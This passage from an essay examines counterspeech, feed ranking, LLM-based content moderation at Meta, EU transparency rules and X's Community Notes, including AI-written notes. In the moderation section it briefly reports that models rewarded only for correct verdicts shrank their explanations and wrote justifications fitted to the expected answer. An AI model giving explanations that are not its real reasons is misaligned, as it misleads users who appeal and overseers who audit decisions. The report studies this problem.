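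Defenders of counterspeech reply that engagement ranking helps answers too. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a non-profit law firm that brings free speech cases, argued this in a brief to a federal appeals court in March. It said that platforms "can amplify the effect of counterspeech" because they promote whatever people interact with, and that a refutation can travel as quickly as the claim. The brief's description of how X's algorithm works relies on a marketing guide to getting more views.

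The formula treats a rebuttal like any other post. If a funny or furious rebuttal had probabilities of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.025 in the earlier example, it would score 0.41 and rank just above the false post. A user can also quote the false post and answer it in the same message, so that people see both. But ranking then favors answers with the same qualities that made the falsehood spread. A careful answer that admits what nobody yet knows will usually rank below a sarcastic one, so Ingber's worry about demagogues applies to ranked feeds too.

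The brief's own cases are less encouraging than they first appear. In October 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI-generated advertisement that showed criminals supporting his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, and deleted it within about five minutes. Critics condemned the advertisement as racist. The response worked quickly, but the critics were condemning an offensive message rather than correcting a factual claim that people had believed. In August 2024, Donald Trump shared fake images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Commenters objected at once, but Swift did not respond publicly for more than three weeks. When she did, she could reach hundreds of millions of followers on Instagram. The baker has no such audience and needs the correction to spread before market day on Saturday.

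### Who sees the falsehood

Only a few people may have seen a false claim and so need the answer. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and examined what those accounts could have seen during the 2016 election. One per cent of the accounts received 80 per cent of the exposure to fake news sources, and 0.1 per cent did about 80 per cent of the sharing.

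Most people saw few of these stories, so they lost little if the rebuttals never reached them, which is some comfort to supporters of the sunlight argument. This low exposure also suggests that surveys about "misinformation online" exaggerate how much of it an ordinary user sees.

The evidence is worse for the reach premise. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler compared Americans' web traffic with fact-checks during the same election and found that fact-checks of fake news articles almost never reached those articles' readers. Heavy readers of fake news were disproportionately people who already preferred news that agreed with them. As the "not interested" example suggests, ranking by predicted reactions will tend to keep corrections away from such people. Even a group this small can sustain a measles outbreak if its members live in the same few towns.

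The studies also count only what researchers or fact-checkers have classified as false or unreliable. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) examined vaccine links that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views. An accurate article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination received nearly 55 million, though investigators had not established that the vaccine killed him. Allen and colleagues estimated that accurate but alarming stories did about 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the flagged falsehoods, mainly because far more people saw them. Fact-checkers have nothing to refute in such a story, so readers need a missing fact instead, such as how many healthy people die in any two weeks, and that fact has to reach a very large audience.

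### Other ways to rank

A platform could ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their reactions. Milli and colleagues tested this by ranking posts according to users' ratings. Anger and attacks on the other side became less common, but for political posts the change came mostly from removing attacks on the user's own side. When the researchers used hostility only to break ties between equally rated posts, they could reduce hostility without favouring one side as much. Ranking by stated preferences alone might bury rebuttals of a user's own beliefs.

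Platforms can also rank particular kinds of post lower. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025) reports a ten-day test of this on the feeds of 1,256 consenting X users during the 2024 American election campaign. An LLM identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and a browser extension moved them down in some participants' feeds and up in others'. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

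The experiment measured feelings, not accuracy, but its result is still relevant to corrections. The models in *The Misinformation Age* suggest that people who distrust the other side discount its evidence, so a reader who feels slightly warmer towards an opponent may give the opponent's rebuttal slightly more weight, though the experiment didn't test this.

#### Approval across groups

In 2022 the technologist Aviv Ovadya proposed that platforms reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, which he called bridging-based ranking. A bridging algorithm scores posts in this way. The simplest version would sort users into two groups by their past behaviour and score each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. The figures in the table are invented.

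| Post | Group A approves | Group B approves | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan attack | 80% | 6% | 43% | 6% |
| Correction that both groups accept | 36% | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Correction that group B rejects | 70% | 8% | 39% | 8% |
| Health rumour that both groups like | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Ranking posts by average approval puts the partisan attack above the correction that both groups accept, while ranking them by the lower of the two groups' approval ratings puts the correction well ahead. The second method gives Mill's calm bystander more influence, because a post has to persuade people outside the speaker's own side. It also makes it harder for one faction to promote a claim by repeating it.

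But groups can agree on a false claim or disagree about a true one, as the bottom half of the table shows. A health rumour with no political slant scores highest, while a correction that one group refuses to believe scores hardly better than the attack. The method therefore fails for claims such as the one that the 2020 election was stolen, where holding the false belief is itself a mark of group membership. Someone running many fake accounts could also place some in each group to fake agreement. X already uses a more elaborate bridging formula to decide which Community Notes to show, but a formula applied to the whole feed would have to score far more content.

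#### Feeds that users choose

Users could also pick their own ranking. X lets them switch to a chronological feed, and the social network Bluesky lets anyone publish a ranking formula that others can use. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Piccardi and colleagues' extension suggests that an outside group could supply a different ranking without the platform's help, at least on a desktop browser.

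Letting users choose their feeds should appeal to anyone who distrusts censors and to supporters of Scanlon's 1972 theory, but it is less promising as a way to spread corrections. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76 per cent of users had stayed on the default algorithmic feed, and those who had left it were more educated and read more hard news. The people most likely to choose a feed with plenty of fact-checks are probably those who need them least. Users who enjoy a conspiracy theory can also choose a feed devoted entirely to it.

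#### Sending the answer to those who saw the claim

None of these designs sends the correction specifically to the people who saw the false post. A platform could do that because it records who saw each post. X already uses these records to avoid showing someone the same post twice. It could also use them to give a correction extra weight in the feeds of people who saw the false post, or to send them a message. Facebook tried something similar in April 2020, when it began showing messages about COVID-19 myths to people who had liked or commented on harmful false posts that it later removed.

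This would satisfy the reach premise more directly than any change to the general formula, and it would leave the original speaker free to speak. But if the answer took a week to write, it would come too late for a missile alert or for Saturday's bread. A law requiring it would raise the question of whether ranking is protected speech. And before a platform can send anything, someone has to decide whether the post was false and which answer is right, and nobody in the bakery group could have done that on the Monday night.

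## Moderation by AI and who can check it

The censor premise is that no available censor would do better than open discussion. On the largest platforms, that censor is increasingly an AI system. It can judge a post within seconds of publication, so it could prevent harms that a rebuttal would come too late to stop. But a company owns the system, writes its rules and keeps most of the evidence about its mistakes.

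### How software applies a written rule

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,400 in X's and 26,300 in Meta's. Platforms have long enforced such policies with classifiers, which are models trained on posts that people have labelled as violations or as permitted. A typical classifier learns which words and images went with removal in the past, without ever receiving the rule itself. It therefore handles satire and new slang badly, and a new rule usually requires new examples.

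An LLM can work from the text of the rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta does this.

1. Prompt. The software gives the model its instructions, the policy and the post. It may add details of the account, such as the user's country and follower count.
2. Reasoning. The model works through the policy step by step and reaches a verdict.
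3. Score. The software calculates how probable the model considers a violation.
4. Threshold. If the probability reaches a number that the company has chosen, the software treats the post as a violation.

A lower threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts, so choosing it is as much a policy decision as an engineering one. A company can also set two thresholds, for example removing posts that score above 0.95 and sending those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer.

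People write the rules, supply the examples, review uncertain cases and hear appeals. Liu and colleagues report that policy staff at Meta first label a few hundred posts to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. The software extends these few human judgements to an enormous number of posts.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models' verdicts did not reliably depend on the particular criterion in their instructions. The models gave too much weight to surface cues, and on one set of examples they often missed cases that were unsafe because of the speaker's intent.

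A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models also increasingly wrote justifications to fit the expected answer. Adding a reward for good reasoning reduced these problems. Where they remain, a user who appeals may be arguing against a reason that played no part in the decision.

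### The base rate

Suppose a platform receives a billion posts, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1 million, break its rules. Its software catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If the platform removes everything the software flags, it removes 950,000 posts that break the rules and about 10 million that don't. Fewer than one removal in eleven is correct, even though the software judges about 99 per cent of all posts correctly. This happens because there are 999 permitted posts for every violation, so even a small error rate among them produces more wrong removals than right ones.

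A base rate of 0.1 per cent is realistic for a single kind of violation. TechRound reports that in early 2025 bullying made up 0.07 to 0.08 per cent of the content people viewed on Facebook, and violent and graphic material about 0.09 per cent. Those figures describe what people saw after Meta had removed some posts, so the share among all new posts is probably higher.

Majumdar and colleagues measured the effect on real posts from Bluesky. Among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84 per cent broke the rules, and 87 or 88 per cent of the flags from four leading models were correct. Among 1,000 random posts, 2.7 per cent broke the rules, and only 31 to 55 per cent of the flags were correct. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught about 18 of the 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 of the other 973 posts, or 1.5 per cent. The 1 per cent in the example therefore does not overstate how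 often the software wrongly flags posts.

A higher threshold changes the outcome. The second column below uses invented rates for a more cautious setting.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 95% | 60% |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Right removals | 950,000 | 600,000 |
| Wrong removals | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |
| Violations left up | 50,000 | 400,000 |

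At the high threshold, about six in seven removals are correct, but eight times as many violations stay up. Bluesky's own system seems similarly cautious. None of its flags on the random posts were wrong, but it found only 12 per cent of the violations. So the base rate is a strong objection to automatic removal at a low threshold, but a much weaker one to automated moderation in general.

Misinformation is probably harder to judge than these tests suggest. Bluesky's main labels cover things like nudity, threats and rudeness, which a model can usually recognise from the post itself, but nothing in the bakery rumour would have revealed that the three families had a stomach virus.

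Human reviewers could catch most of the wrong flags, but it would take a lot of labor. At 30 seconds per post, checking all 10.9 million posts flagged at the low threshold takes about 91,000 hours. If a billion posts arrive every day, that is full-time work for more than 11,000 people.

Appeals take less work because the platform rechecks only the posts whose authors complain, but they also correct fewer mistakes. If 10 million posts are wrongly removed, one in ten of their authors appeals, and reviewers decide nine in ten of those appeals correctly, the platform restores about 900,000 posts and leaves 9.1 million down. Some restored posts will come back too late to be useful, such as a true warning about Saturday's bread that reappears on Sunday.

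### Meta's change in 2026

Meta had already ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. In March 2026, it announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its remaining rules across its apps and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). These had included firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

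Meta reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It said they also caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. People would still make the riskiest decisions, it said, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled. Meta's examples were about scams, impersonation and similar abuse, so they show little about how well the systems would assess a disputed claim.

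By June, LLMs had taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The figure of half covers only cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, which presumably include many of the hardest, although *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as half of all content review. The Financial Times's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said the new systems were better.

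In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports their complaint that the AI systems remove legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes an employee who said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake. Repro Uncensored, a monitoring group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, though some of the rise may come from more users reporting their cases to the group.

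Meta replied that its newest systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 per cent more violations. It added that users can appeal, and it denied any political bias.

Meta's figures and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. A fall of 13 per cent could mean 87 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions instead of 100, or about 9 instead of 10. If the software also makes 15 per cent more decisions than people did, the total number of mistakes is about the same as before.

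An average can also hide less accurate moderation for some users. Suppose human moderators make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and 80 per cent of decisions concern English posts. If the software makes 25 per cent fewer mistakes than they do in English and 35 per cent more in other languages, it makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing error rates for each language and each rule.

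### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

Meta's figures measure how often its software applies a rule correctly, not whether the rule is right, and Facebook got a rule wrong during the pandemic.

Before 2020, the large platforms generally refused to remove posts just because they were false. Douek (2025), in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*, explains why they made an exception for COVID-19. The platforms argued that false claims about the virus were more likely to cause physical harm directly, and that bodies such as the World Health Organization could settle what was true. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said it was easier to set policies that were "a little more black and white".

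The platforms soon went beyond this reasoning. In early 2021 Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, and users who repeated it risked losing their accounts. Facebook lifted the ban about four months later, in May.

The claim was still unproven when Facebook lifted the ban. By then, scientists were publicly calling for a fuller investigation, and President Biden had ordered American intelligence agencies to look into the virus's origin. Facebook had treated an open question as settled, which is the error Mill expected of censors.

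But the ban fell short of the total suppression that worried Mill most, because Twitter and YouTube allowed the claim and researchers could still argue about it elsewhere. That may be why Facebook reversed itself within months. Critics also tend to confuse the claim that the virus escaped from a laboratory with the claim that someone manufactured it, though a person can believe that a natural virus escaped.

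The ban also had little to do with preventing physical harm. Douek contrasts a person who swallows a fake cure without knowing it is dangerous with one who deliberately burns down a phone mast because he thinks 5G spreads the virus. A theory about where the virus came from is even less likely to make anyone swallow something harmful. Douek concludes that platforms should remove false medical claims only where there is a clear link to a specific and concrete harm. She accepts that there may have been no good answer when many people feared that leaving falsehoods up would lead to deaths.

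In March 2021, Facebook's rules mistakenly prohibited posts that called the COVID-19 virus man-made. Better software would have made this mistake worse. Software that enforced the rule perfectly would have removed every such post, whereas careless human reviewers would have let some through. As enforcement improves, a mistaken rule does more damage, so the people who write the rules need to be more certain before they ban a claim.

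### One model, one mistake

Software can also misapply a sound rule in the same way everywhere. Suppose 1,000 people post the same true warning about a new disease. If each post goes to a different human reviewer, and each reviewer independently errs one time in ten, the platform removes about 100 posts and the other 900 still spread the news. A single model that misjudges one such warning in ten will probably treat all 1,000 posts alike, because they make the same claim in similar words. Over ten different warnings, each posted 1,000 times, the model and the reviewers would each wrongly remove about 1,000 posts, but the model would remove every copy of one warning.

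Moving to another platform helps only if that platform's software makes different mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues found that models from different developers usually labeled a post the same way. Most of that agreement presumably came from both models being right, so it doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. But it does mean users can't assume a second model would be an independent check.

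Replacing the model can also change decisions on millions of posts even if the published rules stay the same. heise reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark.

Uniformity also has advantages. A company can correct a shared mistake everywhere at once. An outsider could test a single model by running the same thousand posts through it in several languages, which nobody could do with thousands of human reviewers. The outsider would need access to the model, its instructions and its threshold.

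### Silent demotion

People can argue about a removal or a warning label because the author or the readers can see it. When a platform demotes a post without saying so, which users call shadow-banning, the post stays online but hardly anyone sees it. An author who gets 40 views when she expected 4,000 can't tell whether the platform demoted her post or readers weren't interested. She has no decision to appeal, and the people who might have defended her never see the post.

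The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who said Meta's models still remove or shadow-ban harmless posts. Outsiders have little chance of confirming or refuting the shadow-banning claim.

Douek notes that demotion and labels do not suppress speech the way removal does. That is a good reason to prefer demotion when the platform tells the author, because she can object while her post remains available. Secret demotion affects fewer readers than removal would, but it makes mistakes much harder to discover. Sunstein's proposal that platforms make harmful lies less visible is therefore easier to defend if platforms must also notify the authors.

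### Statements of reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose their moderation decisions. A platform that removes or demotes a post for being illegal or breaking its terms must send the user a statement of reasons. Platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database that opened in September 2023. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, pay for an independent audit every year and give researchers access to data.

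The notice to the user resembles Brandeis's fee printed on the advertisement, while the database is closer to a filing with an official. Neither is sent to the readers who would have seen the post.

The act's rule on demotion makes shadow-banning harder, but engineers can still change the ranking formula so that a whole category of posts scores lower. In that case no individual post has broken a rule, and the platform doesn't have to give anyone a statement.

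The statements are often vague. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the act requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark. Most statements in the database cite a breach of the platform's terms and little else.

The database also leaves out the posts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that every published entry names the platform and records whether the decision was automated, but must exclude personal data. A reader can therefore learn that TikTok's software removed a video for breaking a rule, but cannot judge whether the video broke it.

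*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion entries from the eight largest social media platforms between March and October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. The platforms had told regulators that they were taking special measures for the elections, but their entries showed no meaningful change in how much or how quickly they moderated. The platforms may have done little, their measures may have prevented harmful posts instead of removing them, or the categories may have been too broad to show a change. On average, a platform gave the vague reason "scope of platform service" for about 41 per cent of its entries, almost the same share as a year earlier.

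LinkedIn's entries were more informative. On 11 September 2024 the company reported removing an unusual number of comments, which it labelled specifically as harmful to elections or civic debate. Tessa and colleagues could see that users had posted the comments in mid-July and that LinkedIn had removed them about 45 days later. Outsiders could therefore tell that the company had acted against election misinformation, but very late.

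The database also contains reports that can't be right. In more than 12,000 entries, TikTok reported moderating content before it was published. X reported making 99 per cent of its decisions manually and with no delay, although it mostly acted against synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to detect manually at scale. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that X, Facebook and Instagram all described automated moderation in their own transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database.

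Disclosure has therefore helped outsiders catch companies contradicting themselves. It has revealed much less about whether the companies' decisions were correct.

### Audits, researchers and the fine against X

Outsiders need to read a sample of the posts to judge the decisions. In the billion-post example, an auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen removed posts could estimate the share of wrong removals to within about two percentage points. Finding missed violations would take far more work, because only about one in 20,000 of the remaining posts breaks a rule. Wrong removals, the mistakes that matter most to defenders of free speech, are therefore easier to measure, provided the company shares the posts.

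The EU's first penalty under the act was partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission, the EU's executive, fined X on 5 December 2025 for three breaches. The Commission found that X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms may not use high prices to restrict research or contract terms to forbid researchers from automatically collecting public posts. None of the three breaches concerned X's implausible statements of reasons.

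The fine became part of a wider dispute about free speech between the EU and the United States. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government will join Musk's attempt to overturn it. The Commission punished X for what it hid or misrepresented, not for leaving posts up, so the charge of censorship fits this decision poorly. But a regulator that can impose large fines may influence how a company moderates even when the official reason is transparency, so the reasons for distrusting a censor also apply to the Commission.

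In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, stop forbidding them to collect it automatically, and submit to an outside audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has six months to carry out the plan. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

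Researchers could check moderation better by collecting posts automatically than by relying on the public database. If they copy posts as they appear, they can later see which ones have vanished and still read them, although they can't always tell whether the platform removed a post or its author deleted it.

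## Community Notes and corrections written by AI

Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate corrections, is the fullest trial so far of counterspeech on a large platform. If a note passes the rating process, X displays it below the post it corrects. The post stays up, so its author can keep speaking, and later viewers also see the correction. If notes reached most harmful falsehoods in time, platforms would have less reason to delete posts, and governments would find it harder to argue in court that only a ban could work.

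Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, with a small group of American users. By the end of 2024, nearly a million people had written or rated a note. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since tried the same approach. X, formerly Twitter, accepted its first AI note writer in September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), but still leaves the rating to people.

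### How X decides which notes to show

A note goes through four steps.

1. Proposal. A contributor writes a note about a post they consider misleading and links to a source.
2. Rating. Other contributors mark the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. Scoring. Software calculates a helpfulness score from the ratings and updates it about once an hour.
4. Status. X displays the note to everyone if the score is high enough, and rejects it if the ratings are bad enough. Any note in between keeps the status "needs more ratings", and only contributors see it. The status becomes final after two weeks.

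If X simply counted votes, the side with more raters could publish its own notes and block its opponents'. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from both sides. It treats each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters who call most notes helpful have high leniency. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

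The software starts with only a record of who gave which rating to which note. It searches for the leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint numbers that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones. It has no data on raters' politics, so it infers each rater's viewpoint from whom they tend to agree with. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that in practice this number closely tracks political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones.

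*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for displaying a note. The note's helpfulness score must be at least 0.40, and its viewpoint score must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

An invented example shows why support from one side isn't enough. The same 100 people rate two notes. Ninety lean left (viewpoint −1) and ten lean right (viewpoint +1). For each person, the overall mean plus their leniency is 0.3.

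| Note | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | Total approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Bridging | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the software models the left's ratings as 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and the right's as 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. It attributes 0.5 of the left's rating to a shared viewpoint and only 0.2 to the note's helpfulness. A thousand more positive ratings from the left would barely change that 0.2. The bridging note has less support in total, but both sides like it equally, so the software attributes none of its support to viewpoint.

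The example leaves out one feature of the real system, which is that the score also depends on how many people have rated the note. The software pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, as if the note had started with about nine worthless ratings. By Laprevotte's derivation, this works out as:

helpfulness score = average support × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

Average support is what remains of a typical rating after subtracting the mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. A note's score is lower than its average support, and the gap is larger when the note has fewer ratings. The bridging note has average support of 0.5, so with 100 ratings it scores 0.46 and appears. With ten ratings of the same quality it would score 0.26, and it would need 36 to reach the 0.40 threshold. This adjustment stops a few friends from getting a bad note published, but it also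 holds back good notes that few people rate. In late 2025 X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

A note can therefore stay hidden because too few people have rated it, or because the people who rated it split along political lines. More raters would solve only the first problem. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met all the main conditions except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them had enough average support and lacked only ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent received no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

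### What a displayed note does

People share a post much less once a note appears on it. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with similar posts whose notes never appeared, weighted to match its history of reposts, likes, replies and views before its note appeared. Afterwards, posts with notes gained 46.1 per cent fewer reposts than their comparisons, 44.1 per cent fewer likes, 21.9 per cent fewer replies and 13.5 per cent fewer views.

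Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a larger effect in a larger sample. Across 237,677 posts with more than 431 million reposts in total, notes reduced the spread by 62.0 per cent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. The two results are closer for the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, for which Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimate reductions of 45.6 to 55.2 per cent.

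Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by 55 per cent on right-leaning posts and 42 per cent on left-leaning ones. They had expected notes to work less well on right-leaning posts, because earlier research had found that Republicans were less likely to rate notes as helpful. The chains of reposts also became shorter, which suggests that notes have more influence on people who come across a post through someone else than on the author's own followers. The researchers caution that some users may believe the post just as much but be less willing to endorse it in public.

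These reductions apply only to engagement after the note appears, and Laprevotte cites studies in which roughly 80 per cent of a post's engagement had taken place by then. Suppose a false post would collect 1,000 reposts without a note, 800 of them before the note appears. A note that cuts the remaining 200 by 46 per cent prevents 92 reposts, or about 9 per cent of the total. A cut of 62 per cent would prevent 124, or about 12 per cent. Slaughter and colleagues measured a similar reduction of 11.6 per cent in reposts over the whole life of a post, which implies that about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared.

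Notes that appeared quickly did much more.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Speed may not explain the whole pattern, because posts that get a quick note may differ in other ways. In the slowest group, views grew faster after the note than they would have without it, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post.

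Views matter more than reposts for the reach premise. The average post in the study had 2.73 million views two days after its note appeared. On the study's figures, about 1.7 million of those came before the note, so even on posts that got a note, more than 60% of views were of the falsehood without the correction. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) looked at the whole programme and found no statistically significant fall in reposts or likes of misleading posts when Twitter expanded it. It attributes this to notes appearing too late for the most viral stage.

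### Few notes, mostly accurate

Displayed notes are usually right, at least where the evidence is settled. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97 per cent were entirely accurate. That is impressive for volunteers, but the notes had already passed a demanding test to be displayed, and medical sources largely agree about vaccines.

When critics complained in 2024 that too few notes appeared on X, Keith Coleman, who runs the programme, defended the test for displaying them by saying that notes are effective because of their quality, according to Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*. A strict test for notes, like a high threshold for removing posts, produces few mistakes but leaves many falsehoods untouched. X displays only about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

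The falsehoods left untouched may even gain credibility through the implied truth effect, though Slaughter and colleagues could not test for this.

### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

In 2025 Meta ended its programme of using outside organisations to fact-check posts in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg said the programme had led to "too much censorship", which professional fact-checkers strongly dispute. Meta replaced it with its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, built on X's published algorithm. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards ending fact-checking there. These details come from The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, one of Meta's fact-checking partners. According to the report, the Oversight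 Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, did not consider notes an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since the change. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the vote. About a quarter concerned American politics. Many of these gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. But some corrected false posts by politicians, which Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag under the old programme.

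Meta says it publishes about 240 notes a day across the three services. Laprevotte reports that this is about 6 per cent of the notes users propose, a lower share than on X. Outsiders can't easily find out what happens to the rest. The Oversight Board said in March that Meta had promised to publish data "on par" with X's, which would include the ratings for each note. So far, Meta has provided a page linking to about 40 recent notes. Mantzarlis got his larger collection from a data feed behind that page, and it contains none of the notes raters turned down.

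Community Notes may also depend on the fact-checkers they are replacing. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes about well-documented falsehoods often rely on professional fact-checks. A volunteer can find and summarise a fact-check in minutes, but someone first has to do the reporting, such as telephoning a county clerk. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, volunteers may have fewer fact-checks to link to.

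### AI systems as note writers

Writing Community Notes takes work, and AI can do much of it. Anyone can now connect an AI note writer to X if it passes a test and stays within a quota, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company.

Before admitting a writer, X checks that writer's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95 per cent must link to a working web page, and software must find at least 98 per cent free of harassment and abuse. A separate model predicts whether raters would think the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 later submitted a real note, and 19 of those are still active.

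An AI writer's daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes displayed minus the number rejected, divided by all its notes except undecided ones with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. Human writers have an average hit rate of about 1.4 per cent, because raters reject their notes almost as often as they approve them.

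AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether a post is true. The shortest list contains about 430 posts a day, all with several requests. The longest contains about 24,000, and a single flag is enough to put a post on it. The median post is about three hours old on the longest list and ten hours old on the shortest.

X's own system, the Community Writer, is by far the largest user of this arrangement. One model predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X and draft notes, and other models filter out drafts that raters would probably dislike. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. The table shows the results for June 2026.

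| Share of the total on X | Community Writer | All other writers, human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% | 59% |
| Displayed notes | 52% | 48% |
| Views of displayed notes | 55% | 45% |
| Ratings used | 22% | 78% |

The Community Writer therefore uses about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as other writers do. This matters because ratings are now scarcer than notes. AI can draft as many notes as X will accept, but a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer.

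R Street Institute's earlier evaluation, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found a similar advantage for AI writers in general. It covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI accounts wrote only 7.4 per cent of notes. X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human notes, and AI notes used 304 ratings per success, compared with 908 for human notes. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8 per cent of AI notes and 68.5 per cent of human notes succeeded. The median wait for a verdict was about six hours for both, because people do the rating in either case.

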